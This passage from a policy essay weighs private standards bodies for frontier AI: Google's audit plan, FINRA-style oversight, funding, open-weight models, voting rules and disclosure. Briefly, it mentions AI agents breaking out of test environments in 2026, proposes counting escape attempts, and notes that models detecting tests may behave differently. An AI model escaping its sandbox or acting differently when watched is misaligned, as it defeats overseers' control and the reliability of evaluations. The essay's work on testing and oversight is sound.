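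Google's proposal would begin with yearly "procedural" audits of whether a company had followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every audit at this stage. Auditors would later check compliance with common standards, but Google does not say when. Companies could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor completed the report. The report would go to the FARO in confidence, so customers would not see the results.

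Google would initially use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which companies had to join, then replace it with tests of dangerous abilities. The tests it describes cover cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, but not a model's ability to escape its developer's control, which the European code treats as a separate risk. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticises the proposal for steering lawmakers towards the harms Google has selected. Consumer law already deals with many ordinary harms from chatbots but was not written for loss of control, so the criticism matters most for that risk.

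### The case for private standards

Supporters of private standards argue that the people who build frontier models know most about them. Mueller and Yoo add that governments tend to choose technical standards badly. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) describe how international standards could spell out national rules and make them compatible across borders. But they find it largely unclear what to standardise, when, or who should do it.

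Private bodies can also hire more easily. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's entire budget would pay for about 15 of them. Thomas also notes that FINRA can put minor rule changes into effect at once, though they can be reversed within 60 days. An AI body with the same power could update a test as soon as a new model made it too easy.

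Congress could in theory give a government agency the same freedom over pay and procedure. Thomas replies that it has never done so, but has repeatedly created supervised private regulators for finance, electricity grids and horse racing. This is a practical argument for supervised private standards, and it gives little support to an unsupervised authority.

Mueller and Yoo argue that the best private standard wins through competition, which doesn't support a single authority either. If several bodies certified AI companies, each company could choose the one that suited it. A strict body might attract companies that wanted to reassure customers, but a lenient one would be cheaper. Brokers can't choose a more lenient body because FINRA is their only option, but that also removes the competition that Mueller and Yoo value.

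### Objections from outsiders

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but objects to his largest competitors deciding who writes them. Cohere has a commercial interest in weakening those competitors, but his complaint has some force because the three companies plan to write the membership rules themselves.

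Funding raises a similar problem. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an authority financed by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the banks whose products they rated. A fee that every member must pay is less dangerous than one a company can take to a more lenient assessor, but it still leaves the authority dependent on a few very large contributors.

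Thomas suggests instead charging the firms that rent out computing power. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer would have much financial influence. As further protections, he proposes an independent majority on the board and elected industry seats in place of a permanent seat for each company.

Small firms worry instead about getting through a complicated certification. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to do it, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) expects startups and open-source developers to face a "much steeper climb". Thomas replies that training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance will not keep anyone out. This is convincing for a company training such a model from scratch, but less so for a small firm that adapts somebody else's model, or for a university if the threshold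 later falls to cover cheaper models.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest case. The original developer can't monitor or withdraw every copy, and users can remove the safeguards. A standard that required developers to control every copy and keep the safeguards in place would effectively ban these models, which would benefit companies that sell access to closed ones. Exempting them would leave a gap, because publishing a dangerous model's weights doesn't make it safer.

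Thomas would have the government test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those that pass. A business could use a registered model if it declared that it had not weakened the safeguards. This would help small developers, but the businesses most likely to misuse a model are the most likely to make a false declaration. He would also leave these firms without votes in the private body and make them answer directly to the government. That protects them from rules written by their competitors, but it also excludes people who know how open models behave.

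### Numerical tests and review dates

Automakers' 2016 pledge on automatic emergency braking specified a speed and a result, so anyone could see how little it required, and NHTSA could later demand more. ISO/IEC 42001, like UL 4600 for driverless cars, contains no comparable figure for a regulator to raise. AI standards should therefore set numerical requirements wherever a developer can measure something relevant.

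To address break-ins like those by AI agents in 2026, a standard could require a developer to give an agent repeated opportunities to escape its test environment and record how often it succeeds. This would be far more practical than driving 250 million miles to test driverless cars. By the formula used for those cars, about 3,000 independent trials without an escape would show with 95% confidence that the escape rate under those conditions is below one in a thousand.

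If a standard requires a test, developers may train for it, and a model that detects the test may behave differently elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues consider the science too immature to certify a model on one set of results. They would instead certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring. A standard can require processes and monitoring as well as a test, as long as the standards body treats the test score as provisional and publishes how uncertain it is.

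Fixed review dates matter more for AI standards than for ladder standards. California's computing threshold and the edition of the ETSI standard cited in Britain's device rules are already out of date. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 would be due for review by the end of 2028. A yearly review would suit AI tests better, although it would take up scarce experts' time and make it harder for companies to plan.

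Hassabis's proposal also needs a date for making the tests compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear path to compulsory ones. The carmakers met their deadline, but legislators postponed the AI Act's when the standards were late. A deadline therefore works better if the regulator has a simpler rule ready to use in the meantime.

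In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) goes further, proposing that federal standards never fall below a level already set. This would stop a later committee from weakening them. But it could also preserve a bad test, and drafters who know they can never relax a requirement may start with an easy one. Allowing a reduction only after the regulator has published evidence for it would avoid both problems, though a regulator friendly to industry might find that evidence too readily. ARI's whole scheme would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a review but give opponents a chance to let every standard lapse.

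### Votes, money and public data

UL's ballots on blade-stopping table saws failed even though the Consumer Product Safety Commission's staff supported them. Outsiders who can only comment have even less influence. FINRA's board offers a better model. If its 22 governors decide by simple majority, the 12 public governors can pass a rule without any industry votes, while the industry governors need votes from at least two public governors. Under ASTM's 90% threshold, a small group of companies could block the same rule.

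A board with many outside members can still gradually move away from public priorities as those members acquire conflicts of interest, a problem Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift". They would reserve seats for public-interest groups and allied governments, and bar AI companies from funding the writing of safety specifications. Companies could still pay for shared testing equipment. Taxpayers or foundations would then have to fund the drafting, and they may pay too little to attract people who understand frontier models. Congress has so far offered CAISI much less than FINRA collects in fees.

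Publishing compliance data takes fewer resources. Because American plants had to report their toxic releases, researchers could show that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, and the yearly survey of connected devices shows which manufacturers ignore British law. In frontier AI, Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether companies' safety claims are accurate. Google's confidential audit reports would leave that problem largely unsolved, and so does the halt to CAISI's publications.

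Some secrecy is necessary, because a full report on how a model helps hackers would help hackers too. Companies may also be less open with an auditor who will publish their mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. The public level should include the number of incidents and whether the company fixed each problem on time, since neither helps an attacker much.

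### A regulator that can reject a clause

The European Commission denied legal benefits to the optional-password clause in EN 18031, and the FAA strengthened a weak clause in its drone standard without waiting for ASTM to vote again. An AI standards body needs a supervisor with the same power. The SEC can add to or delete from FINRA's rules. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity grid's standards body to propose a standard on a particular subject, but has no good remedy if the proposal is inadequate.

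Thomas would give an AI supervisor both powers and let it write its own rule if the private body missed a deadline. He expects that without such pressure the body would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. The Cyber Resilience Act already puts similar pressure on device manufacturers.

The risk is that an administration could use the power to favour one developer or remove a safety rule it disliked. The secret negotiations over model releases in 2026 make this a realistic concern. Giving the power to a different agency would not help much, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas would require the supervisor to publish its reasons, take public comments and defend its changes in court, and would let only the private body's own board remove its members. These protections would slow urgent corrections, so the supervisor might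 also need a temporary emergency power.

### Leaving the law free to go further

The Consumer Product Safety Act made the table-saw rule harder to adopt by requiring the Consumer Product Safety Commission to rely on a voluntary standard if it was adequate. The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from banning driverless cars whose makers had prepared a safety case. Congress should not attach either kind of provision to an AI standard, because the tests are too new for anyone to know whether they are adequate.

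*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposes letting federal law override state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Google seems to defer to the federal government on national security but takes no explicit position on state laws.

If states can add requirements, developers might face several sets of tests for the same model, and they would lose a strong reason to join a standards body that could otherwise protect them from state law. Thomas suggests that federal agencies buy AI only from companies that follow approved standards, which would give developers another reason to join without limiting what a state could require.
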